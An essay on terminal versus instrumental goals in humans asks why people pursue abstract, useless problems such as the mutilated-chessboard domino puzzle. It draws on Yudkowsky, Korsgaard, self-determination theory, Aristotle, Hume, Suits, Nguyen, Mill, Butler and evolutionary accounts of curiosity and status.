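# Terminal and Instrumental Goals in Humans: Why People Work on Abstract Problems

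## Terminal and instrumental values, and how to tell them apart

A terminal value, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake; philosophers also call it a final end. An instrumental value, or instrumental goal, is something an agent wants only because the agent expects it to lead to something else they want. For most people, getting a train ticket is an instrumental goal and their children's well-being is a terminal one. Work on abstract problems is harder to classify, because mathematicians and hobbyists spend years on questions whose answers have no use to them, and it is not obvious what they want.

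A woman has spent most of the evening with a pencil and squared paper, working on a well-known puzzle. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares, and she wants to know whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover the 62 that remain. They cannot, because every domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour. Nobody is paying her, and she has no practical use for the answer. She could find it on her phone faster than she can draw another grid, but she doesn't look, which raises the question of what she wants from the puzzle.

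### A small decision system

People handle means and ends easily in everyday planning. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, describes someone who pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then takes them out when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. Yudkowsky thinks confusion starts when people talk about goals in the abstract, and English makes it worse by using "want" for both saving a sister's life and giving her penicillin.

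To pull the two apart he sets out a decision system with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies;
- a list of actions: give her penicillin, or don't;
- a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1, and without it the figures are 0.3 and 0.7.

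The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome times its probability under that action, added up over the outcomes:

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The system picks the action with the higher figure, so the sister gets her penicillin.

In this scheme the terminal values are the numbers in the utility function. There is a number for the sister's survival but none for penicillin, which matters only because it affects her chance of surviving. Suppose the brother becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, so the two sets of probabilities swap. The expected utilities are now 0.3 with the drug and 0.9 without, and he fights to keep it away from her, though he wants exactly what he wanted before. The main practical difference between the two sorts of value is that a change of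 factual belief can reverse an instrumental value while leaving the utilities unchanged. If the woman with the dominoes is practising for a job interview, she should go to bed when she learns that the interviewer has stopped asking puzzles, but if she wants the answer for its own sake, the news is irrelevant to her.

One terminal value can outweigh another without turning it into a means. Yudkowsky considers the objection that he would not give his sister penicillin if curing her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Her survival is still a terminal value for him, not a means to a world without black holes. In the formalism, an outcome includes everything that follows, so "sister recovers, Earth disappears" is a single outcome with its own very low utility. Similarly, the solver will drop her pencil if the kitchen catches fire, but an onlooker can't tell from that why she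 picked it up.

Instrumental values have no place in the four-part version, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return once a planner represents chains of cause and effect. If some state B reliably leads to C, and the planner wants C, it can aim at B without working out the rest each time. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as this kind of shortcut, to be dropped when B would not lead to C. For example, someone who needs to get into his car to buy chocolate does not rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would get him in. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the same idea as a general rule for well-functioning minds, in which instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful.

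Yudkowsky fears that the human brain barely distinguishes terminal from instrumental values. The belief that the state should ban guns feels like the same sort of conviction as the belief that it should save lives, even to someone who holds the first because of the second. He calls the result a "mishmash" of things with conditional value, and suspects that people do not store how each thing came to matter to them. A cached value, which is a stored estimate of how good something is, can then outlast the reason for it. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is more sceptical, stating that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The decision system defines what it would mean to want the solution for its own sake, but it may fit actual people only roughly.

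### Reward and state value

Researchers who build learning agents make the same distinction using the terms "reward" and "state value". Reward is a number for how good a state is in itself. State value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Sitting in a dentist's chair has low reward but, for someone with toothache, high state value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses reward to express a person's terminal goals, and treats a state that is valuable only for what comes after it as an instrumental goal.

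The difference between terminal and instrumental values is hard to see from outside. Suppose an impatient solver expects three hours of being stuck on a puzzle, each with a reward of −1, and then the answer, with a reward of 10. The state value of sitting down to the puzzle is −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. A contented solver enjoys the struggle, at +1 an hour, but cares less about the answer, at 4, so her state value is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. Both will turn down any other evening worth less than 7 and accept any worth more. An observer who sees only those choices cannot tell whether a solver values the work itself or endures it for the answer. Marklund and colleagues give an everyday example: a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health.

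We can distinguish the two solvers by offering them the answer at the start. If nothing else fills the evening, the impatient solver accepts and goes from 7 to 10, while the contented solver asks her friend to keep quiet because she would drop from 7 to 4.

### Wanting, goodness and intrinsic motivation

The phrase "for its own sake" appears in at least three literatures, and writers often confuse the questions it raises. One question is what a person wants for its own sake, which is a fact about her. Another is whether the thing is good. The answers can differ, since people can want worthless things for their own sake and fail to want excellent ones. Psychologists who study "intrinsic motivation" are mostly asking a third question, whether people find an activity satisfying.

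Philosophers writing on intrinsic value have mostly been concerned with goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea through a chain of questions about why it is good to help people in need. The first answer is that it is good that they get what they need. If we keep asking why that is good, at some point we can only reply that it just is. The article also describes a thought experiment by G. E. Moore, who proposed imagining that a thing was all that existed and judging whether its existence would be good. This is of limited help with the domino puzzle, because a person might think a proof in an otherwise empty universe worthless and still badly want one.

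Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that many writers had treated two distinctions as one. The first is between final goods, which are good as ends, and instrumental goods, which are good as means. The second is between things whose value comes from their intrinsic properties and things whose value depends on how they relate to something else. Something can therefore be good as an end even if its value depends on its relation to other things. Her example, as the encyclopedia reports it, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. The philosopher Shelly Kagan says much the same of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which is special because of its history rather than its intrinsic properties.

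Famous problems look rather like that pen. A mathematician may want to settle a conjecture for its own sake, and want it because the conjecture is old and has defeated good people. Those are facts about the problem's relations to others, so its value to her is extrinsic in Korsgaard's sense and final all the same. An argument that runs "she would not care about it if nobody had ever heard of it, therefore it is only a means for her" confuses the two distinctions. Korsgaard objected to the parallel inference about pleasure, from the premise that something is good only if it is pleasant to the conclusion that it is a mere means to pleasure. (Whether people want everything for the sake of pleasure is an old dispute of its own.)

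Intrinsic motivation, as psychologists define it, is narrower than terminal value. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions and not for some separable consequence. A mathematician might find the calculations dreary but carry on because she wants to know whether the conjecture is true. On this definition her motivation looks extrinsic, because the knowledge is separable from the work, even though she may want the knowledge for its own sake. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, blur this a little by describing intrinsically motivated activities as those people do "for their own sake" or for interest and enjoyment. But they still classify as extrinsic whatever people do because they find it worthwhile without enjoying it. A finding of high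 intrinsic motivation among puzzle solvers therefore shows that they find the work interesting or enjoyable, but not whether they would also be content to get the answer from somebody else.

### What the solver might be after

There are at least six candidates.

- That somebody solve the problem. She would be just as glad if a stranger did it. This cannot be all she wants from the domino puzzle, because other people solved it long ago and she knows that. With an open problem, one that nobody has yet solved, it is a real possibility.
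- That she understand it. She wants to see why the dominoes will not fit, and a clear explanation from anyone would satisfy her.
- That she solve it. An explanation from someone else would ruin it.
- The pleasure of solving. Another puzzle, equally absorbing, would do as well.
- Status, meaning respect and voluntary deference from other people.
- Practical use, which for present purposes includes prize money and jobs as well as any use of the answer itself.

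Interest in the problem itself includes both curiosity about the answer and enjoyment of the work, which are different enough to list separately.

People may well want respect for its own sake, so the list does not necessarily run from terminal values at the top to instrumental ones at the bottom. The Alignment Forum entry includes both curiosity and social status among the terminal values that humans seem to have. The philosopher William Frankena's catalogue of intrinsic goods, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes understanding and experiences of achievement, as well as reputation and esteem. So if the woman turned out to solve puzzles to impress her friends, the puzzle would be a means, but impressing her friends could be either a means or an end in itself. The claim that such pursuits are "really" instrumental is a claim about the puzzle, and evidence can count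 for or against it.

Asking a person what she values for its own sake is a start, but people don't know their own terminal values well. Yudkowsky compares discovering them to error-prone archaeology.

### The removal test

A better method is to take away the supposed end and see whether the pursuit continues. If it stops, it was a means to that end. In the supermarket example, the radio bulletin about the earthquake takes away the prospect of chocolate, so the person no longer makes the drive.

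Suppose the solver has moved on from dominoes to an open problem with a cash prize. The table lists what we would expect her to do under each hypothesis, assuming she has only one motive.

| What she wants | A friend hands her a full solution | Someone else solves it first, details not yet public | Her success will stay anonymous | The sponsor withdraws the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That somebody solve it | Stops, content | Stops, content | Goes on | Goes on |
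| To understand it | Reads it, then stops | Waits for the details, or goes on | Goes on | Goes on |
| To solve it herself | Refuses to read it | Goes on and avoids the details | Goes on | Goes on |
| The pleasure of solving | Refuses, or finds another puzzle | Goes on, or finds another puzzle | Goes on | Goes on |
| Status | Takes it if she can pass it off as hers | Stops and looks for another open problem | Stops | Goes on if a solution still earns respect |
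| Practical use | Takes it and uses it | Stops and uses the other solution, if she can | Goes on if she still gets the benefit | Stops if the prize was the use |

Four of the six hypotheses make the same predictions about what people will do if their work is anonymous or the prize is withdrawn. If people carry on after an experimenter withdraws the money, then money was not their sole motive, but the experimenter still can't tell whether they want to know the answer or like looking for it. Giving them the solution is much more informative, though the table still does not cleanly separate wanting to solve this problem from enjoying the solving. To separate those, the experimenter would have to offer a new puzzle of the same quality and see whether the person switches without regret.

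Wanting to be first is hard to classify because it could come from a desire for achievement or a desire for admiration, and either would make her stop once a rival got there. To tell them apart, we can combine two of the conditions and ask whether she would still race if nobody would ever know who won.

Psychologists have used a version of the removal test in the laboratory for decades, called the "free choice" measure. As Ryan and Deci describe it, participants work on a task under different conditions, for instance with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them that the task is over and leaves them alone with it and some other things to do. The more time they spend on the task, the more intrinsically motivated the experimenter takes them to be, on the assumption that no outside reason to do it remains. The procedure removes pay and approval but leaves the question unanswered,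 so a participant who goes back to a half-finished puzzle may be curious about the answer or may enjoy working on it.

### Where the test misleads

People sometimes continue an activity after its original purpose is gone. Someone who trained for mathematics competitions at school may still do a problem every morning at fifty, though she no longer competes. Perhaps she now values the problems as an end, or perhaps she does them only out of habit. We can't tell which just from seeing that she still does them. Waiting longer may help if habits fade without reinforcement, but some evidently last for decades.

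A more serious difficulty is that, according to Ryan and Deci, most intentional behaviour has more than one motive. Suppose that curiosity, enjoyment and status each contribute 4 units of motivation to the solver's evening, for a total of 12, and that she needs more than 5 to make the effort worthwhile. Removing any one motive leaves 8, so she continues. An observer who ran the three tests separately would conclude that none of the motives mattered. If she needs more than 10 instead, removing any one motive makes her stop, and the same observer would conclude that each was her "real" motive. It helps to remove motives in combination, and to measure how much time people give to the problem as well as whether they work on it at all.

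A substitute may also replace whatever the experimenter removed. Ryan and Deci describe a form of motivation they call introjected, in which people work for self-esteem or to avoid shame, without pressure from anyone else. A solver who began by wanting her teacher's admiration may end up wanting her own. Alone in a room, and promised that nobody will ever learn the result, she keeps going because she would think less of herself if she gave up. It seems doubtful that any experimenter could remove that motive. By the free choice measure she would be intrinsically motivated, but Ryan and Deci classify introjected motivation as extrinsic.

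These problems mostly concern people who continue, but stopping doesn't prove that someone valued the work only as a means. Korsgaard wrote that people value some things, such as luxurious instruments like the frying pan, for their own sakes on the condition that they are useful. If that is right, someone can value a thing as an end and still stop valuing it when a condition fails. A mathematician might love a problem for itself, but only while it is a live question that other mathematicians care about. When the field moves on she drops it, just as a colleague who wanted only recognition would. The difference would show if they had to publish anonymously, because she would be happy to do so as long as people still wanted to know the answer, and the colleague would not.

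## Philosophical arguments about studying useless problems

### Where the reasons stop

Aristotle argued in *Nicomachean Ethics* that anyone who wants one thing as a means must want another as an end. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". The woman with the dominoes, for example, might tell a friend that she was drawing another grid to try a new arrangement, which could settle the puzzle. If he asked why she wanted to settle it, she might have nothing to add.

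The argument leaves open where her chain ends, which could be at the solution, the pleasure of an absorbing evening, or her friends' admiration. It also doesn't require all her chains to end in the same place. Critics have often accused Aristotle, who was looking for a single chief good, of overlooking this possibility, though in a later chapter he allows that there may be several ends.

He also allows one thing to be both a means and an end. He thinks we want wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else, and happiness never for the sake of anything else. We want honour, pleasure and reason partly for the sake of happiness, but we would choose them even if nothing came of them, so they pass the removal test. Similarly, a solver who mentions her puzzles in job applications may still want the solutions for their own sake.

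Aristotle's remarks on honour complicate the status hypothesis. People seem to want honour from those who have good judgement and know them well, and he takes this to mean that they want assurance of their own merit. A mathematician who cares what three specialists think of her proof, but doesn't care what journalists think, may be using the specialists' respect as evidence that the proof is good. If so, her anxiety about their opinion doesn't show that she does mathematics to win their respect. This reading won't fit everyone, since some people enjoy applause from anyone.

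In Book X of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle ranks contemplation highest, and says people seem to love it for its own sake because it produces nothing beyond itself. He means reflecting on truths one already knows, so his argument supports contemplating pure mathematics more than doing research in it. He expects that "those who know will pass their time more pleasantly than those who inquire". On his account, someone working on a problem should gratefully accept a friend's solution and spend the evening admiring it, and the hours spent stuck would only be a drawback.

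Aristotle might not count the domino puzzle as contemplation. If it is an amusement, he would say it isn't an end, because we amuse ourselves to rest and then return to work, and it would be childish to toil all one's life for the sake of play. This is mainly a judgement about what is worth wanting. Aristotle knows that many powerful people spend their leisure on pastimes, but he doesn't accept their example as evidence that amusement is an end.

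### Hume on hunting, gambling and algebra

In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that we don't enjoy truth merely as truth. We can establish that two bodies are equal with a pair of compasses or by a mathematical demonstration, and we are about equally sure of the result, but only the demonstration is enjoyable. A long sum in arithmetic gives a conclusion as true and certain as anything in algebra, but doing it is tedious or even painful. And although we love to follow a mathematician's proof, we would get little entertainment if he just told us the proportions of the lines and angles, however much we trusted him. Hume concludes that the pleasure comes mainly from exercising the mind, which explains why someone solving a puzzle doesn't look up the answer.

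Hume argues that mental exercise is not enough by itself to make study enjoyable. Mathematicians could produce algebraic problems or find new properties of conic sections forever, but few take any pleasure in doing so, and most turn instead to what is "more useful and important". He is puzzled that some philosophers ruined their health and neglected their fortunes in pursuit of truths they thought useful to the world, while showing no sign of caring about the world. They would have lost all pleasure in their studies if they had become convinced that their discoveries were of no consequence, even though they were indifferent to the consequences.

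Hume's solution is that importance works on the imagination. A visitor inspecting a city's fortifications enjoys seeing how well the ramparts and bastions serve their purpose because he faintly sympathizes with the people inside, even if he is their enemy. This feeling is too slight to sustain years of study, but according to Hume it only has to fix the attention, and the pleasure then comes from exercising the mind.

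Hume compares this with hunting. A rich man will spend hours hunting half a dozen woodcock and come home pleased, but he gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because nobody eats them. He isn't hunting for the food, since he passes up ten times the profit elsewhere, but he enjoys the hunt only if the birds are edible. Gambling is similar. Many people give up a certain gain to gamble, so they aren't playing just for the money, but they get no satisfaction from playing for nothing. Hume likens the combination of the game and the money to two clear liquids that turn opaque when mixed.

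The removal test handles these cases poorly. The gambler stops when the stakes are removed, so the test classes his gambling as a means to money. But if Hume is right, the gambler needs the stakes to enjoy the game and isn't after the money itself. We can't represent this by adding up separate motives, but we can by multiplying. Suppose his enjoyment is his attention multiplied by the difficulty and suspense of the game, and his attention is zero when nothing is at stake. His enjoyment is then zero if either factor is zero. To find out whether he is after the money, we can offer it to him without the game, an offer he often declines by Hume's account.

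The domino puzzle is a hard case for Hume because it has no use even in imagination. Perhaps its fame is enough to hold the solver's attention. Hume would then predict that she would ignore a similar puzzle that nobody had heard of, such as whether 29 dominoes can cover a board with six squares missing at random. She probably would, but this could also be because the famous puzzle is better. One short idea about colours settles it, whereas the random board may need only patient checking. Hume's evidence about conic sections has the same weakness. Mathematicians may neglect the endless supply of easy results because they would learn nothing new from them, rather than because the results are useless.

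Hume adds that success matters too. Someone who takes up a pursuit for the sake of the activity comes to care about its end "by the natural course of the affections", and is uneasy when she fails to achieve it. A hunter may despise a bird as food, but he is still sorry to miss it when hunting. Similarly, someone who starts on a problem only for something to do may want the answer itself two hours later.

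Hume thinks people also have a different sort of curiosity, the kind they feel about their neighbours. They can only learn their neighbours' business from others, so this curiosity doesn't involve exercising the mind. He traces it to the discomfort of doubt, which an answer from anyone will relieve. A solver could feel both kinds of curiosity at once and be torn over whether to check the phone for the answer.

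### Taking up a goal for the sake of the struggle

Hume's hunter comes to care about the bird without having planned to. In a game people do it on purpose. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, analyses playing a game into four elements, and the domino puzzle has all of them:

- a pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game), a state of affairs that we can describe without mentioning the game: knowing whether the dominoes fit;
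- lusory means, the ones the rules permit: pencil, paper and her own reasoning;
- constitutive rules, which forbid more efficient means: no looking it up;
- the lusory attitude, which is accepting the rules just because they make the activity possible.

His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suits illustrates the attitude with a conversation between two travellers going from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and is annoyed that a rule forbids going through B, the quickest way. He asks Jones to sign a petition against the rule, but Jones refuses because he is in a race. Jones has no particular interest in being at C; he wants to get there before Robinson does, without going through B. When Smith asks why anyone would want that, Jones asks why Smith wants to go to the concert, and Smith can only say that he likes concerts.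 Jones likes races, so Aristotle's chain of reasons ends for both men with something they like, and neither reason looks sillier than the other.

The solver's friend, who offers to read out the answer, is in Smith's position. A mathematician working on an open problem usually isn't in Jones's, because she hasn't refused to take a shorter route, and as far as anyone knows there isn't one. Huang and Ryall, in *On the Relationship between Philosophy and Game-Playing*, argue that most philosophy is a form of game-playing, and that the lusory attitude ultimately determines whether it is. If so, the same work could be a game for one researcher and not for another, since someone who would welcome a shortcut is not playing, even if she enjoys the work.

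Suits's definition does not explain why people play, but he suggests that games let them exercise capacities that ordinary life has no use for, such as a good golf swing. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes achievement players, who play in order to win, from striving players, who take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. We normally choose means for the sake of an end, but a striving player chooses the end for the sake of the means. Nguyen warns that this is not the distinction between wanting something for itself and wanting it for its results. Either attitude can go with either kind of value, as the domino puzzle shows.

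| | For its own sake | For what follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | She wants to have solved it | She wants a prize for solving it |
| Striving | She wants the struggle | She wants to keep her mind sharp |

Nguyen uses an example from his own life to argue that striving play is real, and that people who try hard to win need not simply want to win. He took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and the games are fun only if he tries wholeheartedly to beat her. Suppose they are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games. He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if the players try to win and most fun when they fail. In one, everyone stumbles about with a paper bag on their head, trying to pull off other people's bags.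 The last player still wearing a bag has won, and the best part is watching how long they take to notice. The domino puzzle is slightly similar, because most people have to try in earnest to cover the board before they see why they cannot.

Striving doesn't fit the simple division between means and ends. While the solver is working on a puzzle, she wants the solution for its own sake. She thinks about how to get it, judges each idea by whether it brings her closer, and is disappointed when one fails. But when she decided to spend the evening this way, the solution mattered only because pursuing it would give her a good struggle. Even then it wasn't quite a means, because the struggle comes from her wanting the solution, not from the solution itself. She could fail to solve the puzzle and still have the evening she hoped for, whereas someone who fails to get a train ticket misses the trip.

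So we need to find out both what the solver wants while she works and why she let herself come to want it. The racquetball lessons suggest that we could investigate the second question by offering her a course that would make every puzzle of this type easy. A striver should hesitate to take it, though perhaps not for long if the course would also let her attempt harder puzzles now beyond her.

Nguyen's account of what strivers get from the struggle explains why a friend's solution is a poor substitute for finding your own. Anyone can see that a chess move is elegant, but only the player who finds it experiences her own abilities as just equal to the problem. In her reply to Nguyen, Camp points out that people regularly take up ends in this way, such as knitting or cooking for health or company. Such an end is disposable, meaning that a person can drop it without serious damage to her values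 or her sense of who she is. The dominoes are disposable by this standard, but a conjecture someone has worked on for ten years probably isn't, so Nguyen's model fits an evening's puzzle better than a career.

Harry Frankfurt and David Schmidtz have more to say about long commitments. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Frankfurt argued that wanting things for their own sake is itself useful, because otherwise we would have nothing worth doing and our lives would be empty. In *Choosing Ends* (1994), Schmidtz described ends that we achieve by coming to have other ends, and called them "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery. A doctoral student who needs something to devote herself to has an end of this kind. Before she settles on a conjecture, several would do equally well. If she still regarded it as interchangeable with the others afterwards, she would not have the devotion she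 was looking for. She chose the conjecture because her life needed an end, but she no longer pursues it only as a means to having one.

### Mill on money

People also acquire ends without choosing them. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives the example of money, which has no more original appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles. Its worth lies in what it will buy. And yet many people come to want it for itself, and their desire to possess it can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fall away. Mill thinks the same happens with power, fame and virtue. By long association with what it brings, something that people first wanted as a means becomes an end. (How a learning system might come to do this is a separate question, with its own models and simulations.)

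A child who starts solving puzzles to please a teacher could likewise come to value them for their own sake. If Mill is right, we can learn little from her original motive about what she wants thirty years later. The argument applies equally to status. Mill says fame brings some immediate pleasure but attracts us most because it helps us get everything else. Suppose someone traces a mathematician's love of problems back to a desire for respect and concludes that the problems are "really" a means. By the same reasoning, they should trace the desire for respect back to whatever respect once brought her, though few people who make the claim do so.

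Mill separates this from habit. He says we may keep doing something we no longer want, or want it only because we are set on doing it. A fifty-year-old who still does a competition problem every morning could have an acquired end or just a habit. Mill writes that a person with an acquired end is happy to attain it and unhappy to miss it. That may help us tell the two apart, although people can also be irritable when their habits are interrupted.

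Mill had to reconcile all this with his doctrine that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end. He says that money and virtue, once people want them for themselves, are parts of happiness, as music and health are. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica*, called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". If happiness means pleasure, coins are not part of it, and if it means whatever a person wants for its own sake, the doctrine is true but rules nothing out. Moore could reject the doctrine and still accept Mill's observation that people come to want money for itself.

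### Whether the solver only wants pleasure

Mill also held that desiring something and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same psychological fact. People often express a cruder version of this in conversation when they say that someone trying to solve a problem really just wants the pleasant feeling of getting the answer. If that were true of every desire, every pursuit would be a means to pleasure, and there would be no point in asking whether solving abstract problems was.

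Joseph Butler had already argued in the eighteenth century, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, that pleasure can't explain why we want something, because the pleasure depends on our already having an appetite for it. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, so we must have an appetite for food and none for stones. In the same way, the solver feels a thrill when she sees why the dominoes won't fit and feels nothing when she learns how many floorboards are in the room. She would not have felt that thrill if she had not already cared about the dominoes.

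Butler anticipates the objection that the pleasure is still hers. He agrees, but replies that every desire also belongs to the person who has it, including the desire for revenge that leads a man to certain ruin. If that is enough to make an action self-interested, then all actions are, and we will need new words to distinguish a man who calmly calculates his own advantage from one who destroys himself to hurt an enemy. Butler lists "love of arts" among the desires that aim at something other than one's own happiness. He also thinks that people who constantly focus on their own interest miss many enjoyments, which fits Nguyen's observation that a game is no fun for someone who won't try to win.

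The reply works better for some pleasures than others. Relief at finally knowing does seem to require having wanted to know. But someone can enjoy a smell she had no desire for until it reached her, and the steady pleasure of absorbed work may be like that. In such cases, the prior fit between person and thing is only a disposition to enjoy it. Butler therefore gives us good reason to think that the impatient solver, who endures three hours for the answer, wants the answer, but less reason to think that the contented solver wants anything beyond a pleasant evening.

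Yudkowsky makes a different reply in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He imagines a philosopher who claims that we care only about our own states of mind, so that a mother who helps her son really wants the belief that he is doing well. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, the programmer's term for using one kind of quantity where the program requires another. In his decision system, utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. The philosopher began with a claim about which outcomes she values, and when it failed he switched to a claim about how she ranked her actions. Every decision is caused by something in the decider's head, but that doesn't make every decision about the decider's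 own states of mind. The mother acts because of a thought about her son, and her goal is his survival.

We can test the solver by offering her a choice between a correct proof and a flawed one whose error nobody, including her, will ever notice. Her satisfaction will be the same either way for the rest of her life. If she values only her own states of mind, she should be indifferent, but if she would give up even a little for the correct proof, she wants something besides the feeling. Most mathematicians would presumably make that sacrifice. If the philosopher now says that she enjoys choosing the real thing, he has made the same switch as before, unless he means that this moment of enjoyment is the outcome she is after. That would be a factual claim, and it might be true of some people. Butler's and Yudkowsky's arguments don't rule out that some people do puzzles purely for pleasure.

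### Table legs

Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives in a simulated world. Peer has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He has modified himself to find the work fascinating, and a program he calls his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Before making table legs, he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved several important results in group theory, and it did not bother him that no other mathematician would ever hear of them.

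By the removal test, Peer is a model of disinterested study, because he has no audience, no prize and no use for the theorems. But he wants the table legs in exactly the same way, and a change of settings can make him stop wanting them. If the right editing can make a person want anything for its own sake, then we cannot determine from arguments about the nature of mathematics whether a solver wants the solution for itself.

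Yudkowsky finds Peer's life horrifying. He objects that table legs are not worth a human mind, because the last one taught Peer nothing he had not learned from the others, though he does not deny that Peer wants them. A beginner with a Rubik's Cube can discover ideas such as parity, or a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. The second scrambled cube is less exciting than the first, and a larger cube adds little. Yudkowsky writes, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun." Learning also makes new problems approachable, since group theory is easier to invent after solving the cube. Problems are enjoyable when they lie on the border between the trivial and the impossible, which moves as we learn.

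This explains better than Hume does why mathematicians ignore most of the problems available to them. Once the solver has noticed the colours of the squares, she can solve at a glance every board with two squares of the same colour missing. There are hundreds of such boards, all equally useless, and only the first was fun. If she wants the pleasure of solving, another puzzle can replace this one only if it contains something she does not know yet.

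One commenter objected that solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem is no better than turning the nth table leg. Another asked Yudkowsky to respect the human pleasure of doing things without having to justify their educational value. Part of his answer to the first is that a deep insight makes later problems easier, but this makes learning look like a means. If we solve problems in order to learn, and learn in order to solve further problems, Aristotle's complaint about the endless chain applies to this circle too, so we must want at least one of the two for its own sake.

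Challenge and learning normally come together, so it takes a thought experiment to find out which of them a solver wants. Suppose a drug would erase the domino solution from her memory, so that she could solve the puzzle again tomorrow. She should take it if she wants only the challenge and has no fresh puzzle to hand, but refuse it if she values what she learned. People do sometimes wish they could read a favourite detective novel again for the first time. It is harder to imagine a mathematician choosing to forget a theorem so that she could prove it again, though she might want to remember it only because it will help her solve the next problem.

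## Theory and simulation of how a means becomes an end

Mill explained the love of money by its long association with the things it buys. Natural selection could produce a similar result over many generations by building a liking for a useful activity into a species, so that nobody has to learn what the activity is good for. Someone who claims that people "really" do mathematics for status could mean that they learned to like it through its association with status, or that the liking evolved because it brought status. These two explanations have different implications for what a mathematician wants now.

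### Where a motive came from and what it aims at

In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky uses taste to distinguish the cause of a motive from its aim. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. People with this liking left more descendants, so we inherited it. But someone deliberately trying to spread their genes wouldn't eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because they like them, and they still like them when the cookies do them harm. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds maximized fitness, lettuce would begin to taste delicious to someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients.

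*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes such likings as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter doesn't need to know anything about poison.

Suppose that curiosity spread because curious people found more food, or because their cleverness won them allies and mates. The woman with the dominoes would then have inherited a tendency to be bothered by open questions. In Yudkowsky's decision system, her utility function assigns a value to knowing whether the dominoes fit. Status helps explain why her ancestors had brains that assign such values, but it plays no part in her own calculation. If she learned that puzzle solvers have never impressed anyone, she would carry on. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet people who use contraception want sex while trying to avoid having children.

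The desire for status presumably evolved as a means too, so anyone who uses evolution to infer a hidden desire for status also faces the problem Mill raised with his example of fame.

Still, an evolutionary explanation does not show that people do mathematics out of curiosity. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that its author inherited hunger and worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. People might likewise have inherited a desire for respect and worked out that a good theorem earns it. Mathematics would then be a means to an end in the mathematician's own reasoning, as well as in human evolution.

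### Mathematics as display

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that much of human intelligence and creativity evolved through mate choice, as the peacock's tail did. A large tail is a reliable sign of health because a sickly bird can't maintain one. If intellectual work is a similar display, that would help explain why people choose useless problems. Someone who spends ten years on number theory shows that she has a powerful mind and can get by while using it on something that doesn't feed her. Practical work would show this less clearly, since people also do it for the results.

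In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people hide selfish motives from themselves because this makes it easier to hide them from others. A mathematician who visibly craves applause will get less of it, so she does best if she sincerely believes that she cares only about the problem. Simler and Hanson would therefore expect a status seeker to say that she loves number theory for itself. Their account can also explain some behaviour that is hard to attribute to curiosity alone, such as racing to be first or preferring problems that colleagues admire.

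She doesn't have to be thinking about status for this to work. Daniel Sznycer, who led a study of pride that Estrada reported for the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes the feeling as an internal reward that draws people towards acts that others value. His co-author Leda Cosmides points out that people's feelings have to anticipate what brings approval, because people can't just act at random and find out afterwards. So a solver alone in her kitchen might be proud of a neat argument because it is the sort of thing that impresses people, even if she isn't picturing anyone in particular.

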